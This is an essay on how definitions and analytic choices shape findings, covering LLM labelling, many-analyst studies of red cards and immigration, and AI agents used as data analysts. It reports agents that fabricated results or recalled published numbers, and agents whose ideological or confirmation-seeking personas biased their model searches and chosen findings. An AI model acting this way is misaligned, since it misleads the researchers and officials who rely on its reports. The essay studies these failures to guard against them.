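Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to sort the cases in which a model and a human labeller disagree. A reviewer reads the text and the codebook. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake. If it clearly supports the model, the human label is doubtful. If the rule is badly worded but the underlying definition implies an answer, the researchers can reword the rule. If an answer requires a criterion that the definition does not contain, Tai and Li record the case and leave the codebook unchanged, because they do not regard the problem as a fault in the wording.

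Suppose a codebook defines hate speech as "insulting language about an ethnic group", and a member of the group posts a slur as a joke among friends. Two labellers could disagree about whether the post is hateful without either misreading the rule. Whoever settles the disagreement must risk either counting friends as abusers or missing abuse presented as a joke, so the choice involves a value judgment.

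Human teams often settle such cases without writing down the answer. Tai and Li give the example of a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders, who trained together and refined the rules over several rounds, reached an agreement of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language model using the same codebook has to settle the cases the codebook leaves out, and may do so differently from the original team.

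### What human labels can correct

Researchers can correct a model's mistakes by having people label a random sample of the texts. In the simplest version, they measure how far the model's labels differ from the human ones in the sample, and adjust the total accordingly:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (human share in sample − model's share in sample).

Suppose a model labels 24 per cent of 10,000 posts as hateful. In a random sample of 500, it labels 125 posts, or 25 per cent, as hateful, while human labellers who count only attacks on ethnic groups label 95, or 19 per cent. The corrected share is 24 + (19 − 25) = 18 per cent. On average, the correction removes any bias the model introduced, whatever its cause.

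A second team also counts attacks on religions and labels 150 of the same 500 posts (30 per cent) as hateful. Its corrected share is 24 + (30 − 25) = 29 per cent. Both calculations are sound, and the remaining gap of 11 percentage points comes entirely from the definitions. Labelling more posts would make each team more certain of its own figure but would not close the gap. Correction methods commonly assume that every text has one defined true label, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, and whoever writes the definition determines what that label is.

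Correcting even ordinary mistakes involves a trade-off. Baumann and colleagues found that one method needed only 100 human labels to bring false positives down to the intended 5 per cent, but that correction also raised researchers' risk of missing real differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, as Manski does for missing data, when a codebook doesn't settle how to label some texts. They use disagreement among several models to find these texts, and have people check a random sample in case the models share a default and agree on a doubtful text.

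Language models also make it much easier to follow Alexandrova's advice to check a finding under other definitions. Paying assistants to read 10,000 posts twice would strain most research budgets, but a model can label the posts once under the narrow definition of hate speech and again under the broad one, and researchers can correct each set of labels using a sample labelled by people. If hateful posts became more common after an election under both definitions, the dispute about religion does not affect that finding. If they became more common under only one, the researcher can report both results and ask people, including those the posts attack, which definition a policy should use.

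## Soccer referees and red cards: AI analysts given a fixed question

A soccer referee shows a red card to send a player off for the rest of the match. The number of red cards a player has received is rarely in doubt, but it is harder to agree on what the counts show about referees. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 29 teams of researchers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. This was a *many-analyst study*, in which independent analysts answer the same question from the same data.

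The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and included matches from earlier in their careers. For each player and referee who had met, the analysis teams could see how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale from very light to very dark.

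Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and more red cards, and nine found no significant link in either direction. The estimated odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players received a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, the median would imply 5.2 for the darkest-skinned players, and the extremes would imply 3.6 and 11.6. The highest estimate deserves little weight, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

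### How honest analysts came to differ

The teams chose their own *covariates*, the characteristics that an analyst holds constant to compare similar cases. Twenty teams adjusted for the player's position, since a defender makes more tackles than a goalkeeper. Others added height, age, club or goals scored, and three teams adjusted for none of these. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations. They also differed in how they accounted for players and referees who appear in the data many times, which affects how certain a result looks.

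Four of the teams' results show how little the count of 20 against 9 reveals about the size of the effect.

| Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant link? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| 1.18 | 0.95 to 1.41 | No |
| 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |

Two teams reached the same estimate but opposite conclusions, and one of the 20 teams counted as finding a link had an estimate close to no difference.

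Teams with more statistical expertise varied about as much as the others, and so did the analyses that other teams rated highly, so incompetence does not explain the spread. The team leaders' expectations before they saw the data correlated only weakly (0.14) with their final estimates, although 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

At least one choice, adjusting for a player's club or league, may have been a mistake. The data listed each player's club and league only at the time of collection, but many of the red cards were years older. Ten teams had adjusted for one or both. The organisers asked them to repeat the analysis without these adjustments, then let them decide which version to keep. Molden, a co-author, objected that 150 to 200 players per league move every year, so using the recorded clubs was an error rather than a defensible option. The experts therefore disagreed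 about which choices were matters of judgment, as well as how to make them.

Preregistration would not have removed the variation, as Silberzahn and colleagues point out, because 29 teams could have filed 29 different plans.

One dataset might be unusual. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a much larger project, in which 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses of claims from 100 published studies. At least five people worked on each claim. Of the reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst upheld the original claim.

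If every reanalysis had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34 per cent, which suggests the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Claims from experiments held up more often than claims from observational data, which usually leave an analyst more to decide. The analysts could read the original papers, so some may have followed the published method and others may have looked for something new to say. In the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, Aczel says a single analysis often understates the uncertainty, but the results do not discredit earlier research.

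### The same question for AI analysts

Such projects need hundreds of volunteers. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the volunteers with AI agents, which also let them repeat the same analysis under different instructions. They used the soccer data and two other datasets, and for each they fixed the *estimand*, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate.

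| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer records | Referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI help for programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average times with and without AI, allowing for differences between developers |
| US election surveys, 1948–2020 | People who watch more TV news have policy views that better match their stated ideology | Strength of the link between TV news and a mismatch between the two |

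Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, which removed one source of apparent disagreement and let them compare their agents' estimates directly. In the earlier study, some teams calculated odds ratios and others used different measures, which the organisers then converted.

The agents ran on four language models from 2025, two made by Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent had up to an hour to explore the data, write and run its own code, and report an estimate. It chose which records to exclude, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. It also had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported.

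In pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others repeated published findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI system audit each run. The auditor read the full record of the agent's work, including its code, and scored it on 13 points, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 per cent) passed.

The runs that passed still disagreed. In the election surveys, some found that people who watched more TV news had views that matched their ideology better, and others found the reverse. The researchers show this with a *specification curve*, which plots the results from many defensible specifications in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate marked below it. (A *specification* is one complete set of analytic choices that turns a dataset into a result.) The agents had used different numbers of covariates,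 kinds of regression and ways of calculating uncertainty, and had combined the elections differently. The soccer data and the programming trial produced similar variation.

So a fixed estimand still leaves much of the analysis unspecified. Defining it as the "adjusted difference in the probability of a red card" rules out an odds ratio but doesn't settle which variables to adjust for.

An audit can't close this gap either. It can reject an agent that invented a number or ignored half the data, but two agents that adjust for different covariates may both deserve to pass. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, so it could have missed the same problems in the analyses that it missed as an analyst. The researchers treat the best way to evaluate such auditors as an open question.

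### Expecting a result and looking for one

Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five *personas*, descriptions of the attitude it should take to the analysis. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two were instructions to look for an analysis that supported the hypothesis, one more insistent than the other.

In each comparison, AI analysts with the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas were given the same data and estimand. The share of runs in which they declared the hypothesis supported differed between the two personas by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 points in the programming trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

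Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was likely or unlikely had a modest effect. This matches the human study, in which the team leaders' initial beliefs did little to explain their results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also reports that verdicts for the hypothesis rose only slightly between ordinary runs and deliberately biased ones, from 2 to 5 out of 20 with Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 with Codex. These differences are small enough to be chance. Believing a hypothesis is different from searching many specifications for results that support it, and this distinction also matters in research on immigration and welfare.

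These results are reassuring about a user who mentions a hunch while asking an honest question, but less so about one who keeps asking for a better result. The audit rejected 53 and 57 per cent of runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21 to 23 per cent under the other three. It therefore caught much of the worst work, but more than four in ten of the confirmation-seeking runs passed. An official who received a report from one of those runs would see a sound analysis and might never learn what instructions had produced it. This is why Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

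Even a neutral prompt can produce a biased answer if the user runs it several times and reports only a favourable result. Suppose 30 per cent of honest runs support a hypothesis. The probability that at least one of ten independent runs will support it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Doing this with human analysts would have meant hiring ten teams and hiding the work of most of them, but AI agents can complete the runs in an afternoon. Publishing the neutral prompt would not reveal the selection unless the user also disclosed the number of runs.

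### Giving the agents a written specification

Bertran and colleagues also ran a test that fixed more than the estimand. They gave agents the documented specification of Pope and Pope, one of the 29 teams in the soccer study, and let them depart from it where they thought that was warranted. The agents still had to fill in whatever the document left out.

The resulting estimates clustered around the human team's original figure. The agents made different choices where the document gave no instructions, but those choices did not change the conclusion. For this analysis, the choices that mattered were the written ones, which left the AI system little influence over the answer. This is the best direct evidence in the soccer case that people can settle the important choices beforehand. The result is more impressive in one respect because the agents were allowed to depart from the document and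 still mostly ended up close to the original figure.

Still, the test covered only one specification. Another team's document might omit something important, and the election surveys, where the agents had to construct more of the variables themselves, might need a much longer document. The soccer study is also famous, so its results were probably in the models' training data. The auditor looked for agents that copied a published number, but familiarity with the study could have influenced their choices in ways that are harder to detect. And because the agents could deviate from the specification, the test does not show how reliably they would follow one they disagreed with.

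A short description would probably not have been enough. Two of the 29 teams each used logistic regression, adjusted for two covariates and allowed for repeated encounters by estimating how much individual players or referees varied. One obtained an odds ratio of 0.96 and the other 1.48. Analysts following an instruction that mentioned only those features could have reached either result.

How much the document must contain depends on the question, as Gao and Xiao (2026) found in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American investment fund. For the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, the middle half of the estimates spread over 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variation. If the price doubles and people trade the same number of shares,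 the dollar volume doubles but the share volume stays the same. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Adding the word "dollar" or "share" to the question would have removed nearly all the disagreement.

But for a hypothesis about how efficient the market was, the most influential choice explained only 17 per cent. Someone who wanted to specify that analysis in advance would have to settle many choices without knowing which ones mattered. Running the agents first is an easy way to find out. If their answers differ, people can trace the difference to particular choices, settle those, and run the agents again. The people who settle them should not know which answer each option favours, or they could choose the specification for its result.

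Comparing the agents' analyses can reveal a choice only if at least one agent makes it differently. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) discusses a related problem with the runs of Bertran and colleagues: a fixed list of choices misses some that matter.

Agents that follow a written specification also reproduce its writers' decisions. If the organisers had handed out the document from the team that found 0.96, and the agents had followed it as closely, their answers would presumably have clustered around 0.96. That agreement would not be evidence that referees are fair.

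### Different answers from identical instructions

Even with the same model, data and prompt, an agent may act differently from one run to the next. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task that a junior analyst might do. The models had to combine a Canadian province's records of government appointments, work out who had been reappointed, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and fit a trend. The researchers ran each of several settings ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

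A setting called *temperature* controls how often a language model picks a less probable next word. At zero, the model should nearly always pick the most probable word, but the results sometimes varied even then. Across all runs, the estimated trend differed in size and even in direction. Most runs agreed with a human analysis of the same records that there was no significant trend, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

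Most of the differences arose while the models were preparing the data. Some left out files, read the years differently, or dropped records with no department name. They also sorted the records differently, and this changed which appointment counted as a person's first.

If somebody joins two departments on the same day, a program that counts reappointments anywhere in the government treats the first row as the original appointment and the second as a reappointment. If each department makes ten appointments that year, the order of the rows determines which department has a reappointment rate of 10 per cent and which has a rate of zero. The user didn't ask for either order, and a report probably wouldn't mention it.

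Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the distribution of results. This would expose the sorting problem, and it would make selective reporting harder if the user had to publish every run. But the distribution only shows how often the models make each choice, and the most common choice may not be the best. If 95 of 100 agents measure trading volume in dollars, the results will look precise but still be wrong for somebody who cares about the number of shares.

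Making the agents review each other's work does not solve this. The spread of estimates hardly changed when Gao and Xiao gave their agents written reviews from other AI systems. It shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mainly because they imitated those reports.

### Which of the choices involve values

The order of two rows is an almost purely technical choice. No citizen has an ethical view about it, so there is no reason to convene a panel. The user needs a warning if the order changes the answer, and then a sensible rule, such as counting two appointments on the same day as one. Most of the choices that Cui and Alexander found were of this kind. Such choices could still harm somebody, for instance if a newspaper accused the wrong department of favouring insiders, but people who disagree about politics could agree on how to prevent that.

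Choosing how to account for repeated encounters between players and referees is also mainly technical. The choice can affect whether a result counts as significant, but statisticians can test the methods on simulated data to learn which ones overstate certainty.

Adjusting for a player's position is different. In an invented league, referees give defenders 8 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards 2, whatever their skin tone. Dark-skinned players spend 75 per cent of their matches in defence and light-skinned players 50 per cent. The rates are then

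dark-skinned players: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 per 1,000

light-skinned players: 0.50 × 8 + 0.50 × 2 = 5 per 1,000.

Dark-skinned players receive 1.5 more red cards per 1,000 matches than light-skinned players, but adjusting for playing position reduces the difference to zero. Both results are correct. The adjusted figure suits a league that wants to know whether its referees treat similar players alike. But if coaches put dark-skinned players in defence because of a stereotype, the extra red cards make those players miss matches and perhaps lose wages, and the adjusted figure leaves that harm out. Choosing between the figures is a value judgment because it depends on which unfairness the question is about. An AI agent told to report an "adjusted difference" makes this choice for the league.

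The verdict contains a value judgment too. Bertran and colleagues required each agent to call the hypothesis supported or not supported, and inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported". This rule is convenient for an experiment, but in a league's disciplinary review it would place the burden of proof on the players, since weak data would count the same as evidence that referees are fair. A referees' association might welcome this, while a players' union might think that missing a real bias is worse than wrongly finding one.

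Even a significant link between skin tone and red cards would not show that referees were biased. When the 2018 study ended, 78 per cent of its analysts agreed that players with darker skin received more red cards for unknown reasons. The analysts were much less inclined to blame referee bias, with an average agreement of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The data could not separate bias from differences in how players behaved, so no choice of covariates in this dataset could justify a conclusion in an AI report that referees were biased.

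Bertran and colleagues did not separate their agents' technical choices from the value-laden ones, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from each. A league could still act on the distinction before it sees any results. It could ask for the difference both with and without the adjustment for position, and for an estimate with its uncertainty instead of a verdict. It could leave the choice of regression to the AI system, provided the system ran the reasonable alternatives and reported any that reversed the answer.

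## Immigration and welfare: AI analysts given opposing beliefs

In the soccer experiment, telling an AI agent that a hypothesis was probably true had only a modest effect on what it reported. A later experiment also gave agents a political position on whether immigration makes people less willing to support a welfare state, a question that divides human researchers too.

Some economists argue that North American and European welfare systems differ because ethnic diversity weakens support for shared services. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave the hypothesis to 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams received surveys carried out in 31 mostly rich countries between 1985 and 2016. The surveys asked whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs, health care, housing, decent living standards for the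 old and for the unemployed, and smaller income differences.

Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had mostly found no effect, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it. Breznau and colleagues promised every team co-authorship no matter what it found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

The results still varied widely. Of 1,253 statistical models from 71 teams, a little more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration lowers support, and 17 per cent showed that it raises support. Some teams drew more than one conclusion, for a total of 89. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the teams' choices in detail, but about 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Neither the researchers' expertise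 nor their attitudes to immigration were significantly associated with the results.

### Whether the teams' politics mattered

One of the organisers later changed his mind about whether researchers' attitudes affected their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argue that the first analysis could not have detected political bias, because it compared teams after adjusting for the choices they had made. For example, every team that favours immigration might measure it one way and get +0.01, while every team that opposes it measures it another way and gets −0.01. Comparing teams that used the same measure would then show no effect of political views, even though those views had affected the results through the choice of measure.

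Before seeing any data, the researchers said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and 31 as moderate. The average estimated effect was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for factors such as the teams' academic disciplines and experience widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams to 0.085. Five design choices, including how a team measured immigration and which countries it used, accounted for about two thirds of that gap.

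In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the clear link appears only after adjusting for discipline, which means comparing teams with similar academic backgrounds. Four teams were each alone in their category, so they had no comparison and dropped out of the estimate. With those teams included, the effect was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that this was a coding error and stand by their finding. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman mocked their reply for putting a significance star on results with a p-value as high as 0.20, when the usual limit is 0.05, or 0.10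 in much of economics.

The human evidence is weak because it rests on nine anti-immigration teams and nobody assigned the researchers their politics at random. An experimenter can randomly assign political beliefs to AI agents.

### Twenty agents on each side

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents data on four disputed questions. One was about immigration and welfare. The others were whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas and ran 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with each, 160 in all.

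One immigration persona described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described one who wanted more relaxed laws and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included a request for a particular result.

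Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. After the last round it had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The agents' findings matched their personas. On average, the pro-immigration agents reported an effect 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents did. This means that if immigrants' share of the population rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the two groups' predictions for the share of people who support welfare differ by 2 percentage points. Findings also differed by persona on the other three questions. For instance, agents that started out believing social media is harmful reported larger effects than sceptics did.

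Miao and colleagues calculate a gap of 0.028 for the human teams, and conclude that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of it. The comparison is rough, partly because they labelled human teams "anti-immigration" if the teams expected immigration to lower support for welfare. Someone can expect that effect and still want open borders. In the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report a correlation of only −0.08 between the researchers' expectations and their views on immigration law, whereas the personas combined an expectation with a political view. Borjas and Breznau also find no significant effect of expectations on the estimates. The units may also differ, since Breznau and colleagues describe their effects as standardised, whereas Miao and colleagues read them as changes in percentage points.

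The difference between the two groups of agents doesn't depend on this comparison. It also appeared when OpenAI's Codex replaced Claude Code, and when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any systematic connection with people's attitudes. With the shuffled data, the gap shrank to 0.008. Even when there is no real relationship to find, some estimates fall slightly above zero and some slightly below, so one agent can report +0.004 and another −0.004, a difference of 0.008.

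The agents exaggerated the strength of the evidence even more than the size of the effect. Statisticians often measure strength by Z, the estimate divided by its standard error, and usually call a result significant when Z is above about 2 or below about -2. The opposed human groups differed by 0.6 in Z, and the opposed agents differed by 5.7.

### How the gap grew

Human teams normally hand in only their final models. Miao and colleagues had a record of all ten rounds, so they could see when the agents diverged.

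In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as they tried different kinds of model, and again when each agent picked its main finding. For example, if the two groups' models differed by an average of 0.012 in the tenth round and their final reports by 0.020, the search through models would account for 0.012 of the gap and the final selection for the other 0.008. Both steps contributed substantially on every question.

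The agents' notes give an idea of how this happened. Early on, two agents with opposing immigration personas ran similar simple models and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent noted that the models consistently showed immigration lowering support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that its approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to look at changes within each country instead.

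A good statistician might have made the same change for that reason, because countries differ in many ways besides immigration. The change also did not favour the agent's side, since models that adjusted for stable differences between countries tended to give slightly more negative results. The agents differed in when they looked for problems. An analyst who questions only unwelcome results can have a good reason for every change and still end up with a biased answer.

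The first round may also explain why stated expectations mattered so little in the soccer experiment. Before the immigration agents had seen any results, their personas made almost no difference either. *ForkSCOPE* notes that the soccer agents had general instructions to try different ideas, while Miao and colleagues prescribed seven kinds of choice to vary. Their agents also had to produce 100 results and pick one, which left much more room for a preference to affect the result.

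The immigration personas were also stronger, because they added a political commitment to the expectation and the instructions for every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective. Neither team tried the other's design, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the search and how much from the reminders. The data and the language models also differed.

If the search is the main cause, an easy precaution is to make the agent preregister its main analysis, as the human teams did. The agent could still explore afterwards.

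### Immigrants already present or new arrivals

The choice of how to measure immigration shifted the agents' results most. A *stock* measure is the share of a country's population born abroad. A *flow* measure is net migration, roughly the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave.

| | Born abroad | Recent net migration | Support for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 20% | 0% of population | 70% |
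| Country Y | 8% | 3% of population | 80% |

A researcher can get opposite results without making a mistake, depending on how they measure immigration. Country X has more immigration by the stock measure, and more immigration is then associated with less support for welfare. Country Y has more by the flow measure, and the association is reversed.

Something similar happened with the real data. According to the odds ratios that Miao and colleagues report, a model with an otherwise even chance of a positive estimate would have about a 10 per cent chance if it measured the stock, and about an 84 per cent chance if it measured the flow. The pro-immigration agents used flow measures more often than the anti-immigration agents did, and stock measures less often. In the other choices too, agents with each persona generally devoted more of their models to the options that favoured their side.

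One can object that this isn't a disagreement. Whether a large immigrant population (the stock) lowers support for welfare is a different question from whether a recent wave of arrivals (the flow) does, so the answers can differ without contradiction. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes this criticism of the human study. The teams had two kinds of immigration measure and six kinds of welfare support, so they were testing many hypotheses, and it would have been remarkable if the results had all agreed. Sixteen of the teams also separated the two questions, submitting different conclusions for stock and flow. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, and were never trying to find the best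 test.

Engzell is right about the logic, but people usually ask such questions in the way Breznau and Rinke describe. Miao and colleagues asked their agents how immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes, and a minister would probably ask in much the same words. Someone then has to decide which of the two questions the minister meant. Sometimes the minister's purpose settles it. A minister who is setting next year's number of visas needs to know about new arrivals, so the flow measure is more relevant to that decision.

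Often the answer is going into a speech or a newspaper, and no such purpose exists. The choice of measure is then value-laden. The claim that immigration weakens the welfare state is an argument for admitting fewer people, and the claim that it strengthens the welfare state is an argument against doing so. An agent that reports one measure simply as "immigration" has helped one side, whatever its persona. Most teams of human researchers avoided this problem by submitting at least 12 models, one for each combination of the two measures and six survey questions. The agents had to name a single finding, so some of the selection was built into their task.

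Naming the measure in advance is worthwhile but not enough. Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support, and a gap between the personas remained. The agents could still choose the countries, the survey years, the statistical method and which variables to adjust for.

None of these choices can overcome the limits of the data. Engzell points out that the hypothesis is about what immigration causes, which surveys of different countries in different years can't easily establish.

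### What reviewers could see

Review, the obvious safeguard, did not remove the gaps described above, which come only from analyses that passed it. Miao and colleagues had Codex, running on GPT-5.4, review every final analysis, so that the reviewer and the analyst came from different companies. Of the 160 analyses, 137 (86 per cent) passed, and agents with opposing personas passed at similar rates.

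People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that AI agents had written them. Of the 40, 31 (78 per cent) were passed by a majority of their reviewers. The reviewers often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed 69 per cent. Codex reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40.

These pass rates are less alarming than they may sound, because the reviewers were not looking for bias. They were told to pass any analysis a competent researcher could defend, and not to count a different measure or sample as a mistake. They read a summary of the outcome, immigration measure, countries, adjustments and statistical method, about as much detail as a published paper contains.

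Stricter reviewers would have caught more errors, but they could not have told from a summary of one analysis whether it had been picked from many. One agent might run a single analysis, while another runs 100 and reports only the one that suits its persona. If the two reports are identical, any reviewer who judges only the report has to give both the same verdict.

Reviewers who give scores may notice a little more. In the human study, researchers graded descriptions of other teams' models without seeing the results. Borjas and Breznau found that moderate teams scored higher on average than either pro-immigration or anti-immigration teams. The graders may simply have thought unusual models were worse. Borjas and Breznau point out that an unusual model can be closer to the truth, so a low score is at most a reason to examine the model further.

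### The m-value

To judge whether a result was selected, a reader needs to know what other analyses would have found. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the *m-value*, short for "multiverse value". (A *multiverse analysis* runs many defensible specifications on the same data.) The m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of L and H,

where L is the share of acceptable analyses whose result is as low as the reported one or lower, and H is the share whose result is as high or higher. A result in the middle of the range has an m-value near 1, and one at the edge has an m-value near 0.

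Suppose there are 200 acceptable analyses, 100 with a stock measure and 100 with a flow measure, and a team reports an effect of −0.03. Ten of the stock analyses and none of the flow analyses give −0.03 or less, so L is 10/200, or 0.05. H is far larger, so m = 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, which means the result is low but not extreme.

A p-value measures how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, given a single analysis. The m-value compares the results of different analyses of the same data. One anti-immigration team in the human study reported an effect with a Z of −12.2, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its m-value was 0.03, so very few of the other analyses gave a similar result.

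The other analyses are hard to obtain because researchers rarely record everything they try. Miao and colleagues collected theirs with a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*, using 60 runs on the immigration question, 20 with each of the two personas and 20 with a neutral one. The runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the AI review.

The specification curve for these models runs from clearly negative to clearly positive estimates, with about 71 per cent below zero. The choices behind a model were a good guide to its result. Given the set-ups of one model with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, a statistical program could correctly identify which was which 92 per cent of the time. The middle 95 per cent of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only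 one report and its confidence interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 models from 42 of the human teams. If these models had been like random draws from the agents' collection, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5 per cent did, as did 40 per cent of those with statistically significant results. Significant results are more likely to be extreme anyway, but the figure for the agents' own significant results was only 16.7 per cent. Miao and colleagues regard these differences as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

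It could have other causes. A review had corrected faulty uncertainty calculations in the agents' models, while the human models were compared as the teams had reported them. A team that underestimated its uncertainty would get an extreme Z without selecting anything. About a fifth of the human models also used types of method the agents had not tried. The human teams had submitted plans in advance and could expect co-authorship whatever they found, so they had less reason than most researchers to hunt for a striking result.

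### Which analyses belong in the comparison

A more basic objection is that the m-value depends on the mixture of analyses in the collection. In the example with 200 analyses, the data don't require equal numbers of stock and flow analyses, and a different mixture would give the same report of −0.03 a different m-value.

| Analyses in the comparison | Results of −0.03 or lower | m-value |
|---|---|---|
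| 100 stock | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
| 100 stock and 100 flow | 10 of 200 | 0.10 |
| 100 stock and 900 flow | 10 of 1,000 | 0.02 |

A critic who wanted to dismiss the report could add flow analyses until it looked extreme, and a supporter could insist on using only stock analyses. The mix can also become skewed without anyone intending it. If every model counts equally and an agent tries one measure with 50 sets of adjustments, that measure is counted 50 times.

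In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman summarises a paper she wrote on this problem with Julia Rohrer and Gelman. They value multiverse analysis as a way to show that a result could have been different, but warn against drawing firmer conclusions from it. If the analyses estimate different quantities, as stock and flow models do, the pooled distribution has no clear meaning. Some analyses may also be more plausible than others, and researchers who can't agree on one analysis are unlikely to agree on a whole set. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) adds that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

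Hullman also cautions that the most frequent result is not necessarily the most likely to be correct. Although 71 per cent of the estimates are negative, this does not mean there is a 71 per cent chance that immigration lowers support for welfare. The share depends on the mix of models. If nine in ten stock models and three in ten flow models give negative estimates, an even mixture produces 60 per cent negative estimates, but a mixture with four flow models for every stock model produces only 42 per cent.

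Two collections of analyses can give very different results, as the dispute over whether the human teams' politics affected their findings shows. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis, and political views had a significant effect in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions, and the effect was not significant in 81. Both pairs analysed the same 71 teams. They disagree mostly about which versions are reasonable, and counting versions cannot settle that.

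Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated collection of analyses, and that it depends on the agents, personas and prompts. When they repeated the exercise with Codex, the two sets of m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order. This is good evidence that the choice of AI system mattered little, but weaker evidence that the collection was fair, because two AI systems can share a default.

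Stating the question more precisely would answer part of the objection. A reader could ask for separate m-values for the stock and flow analyses, so that a result wouldn't count as extreme merely for answering a different question. People would still have to agree on which countries and adjustments are reasonable within each group, preferably before anyone runs the models.

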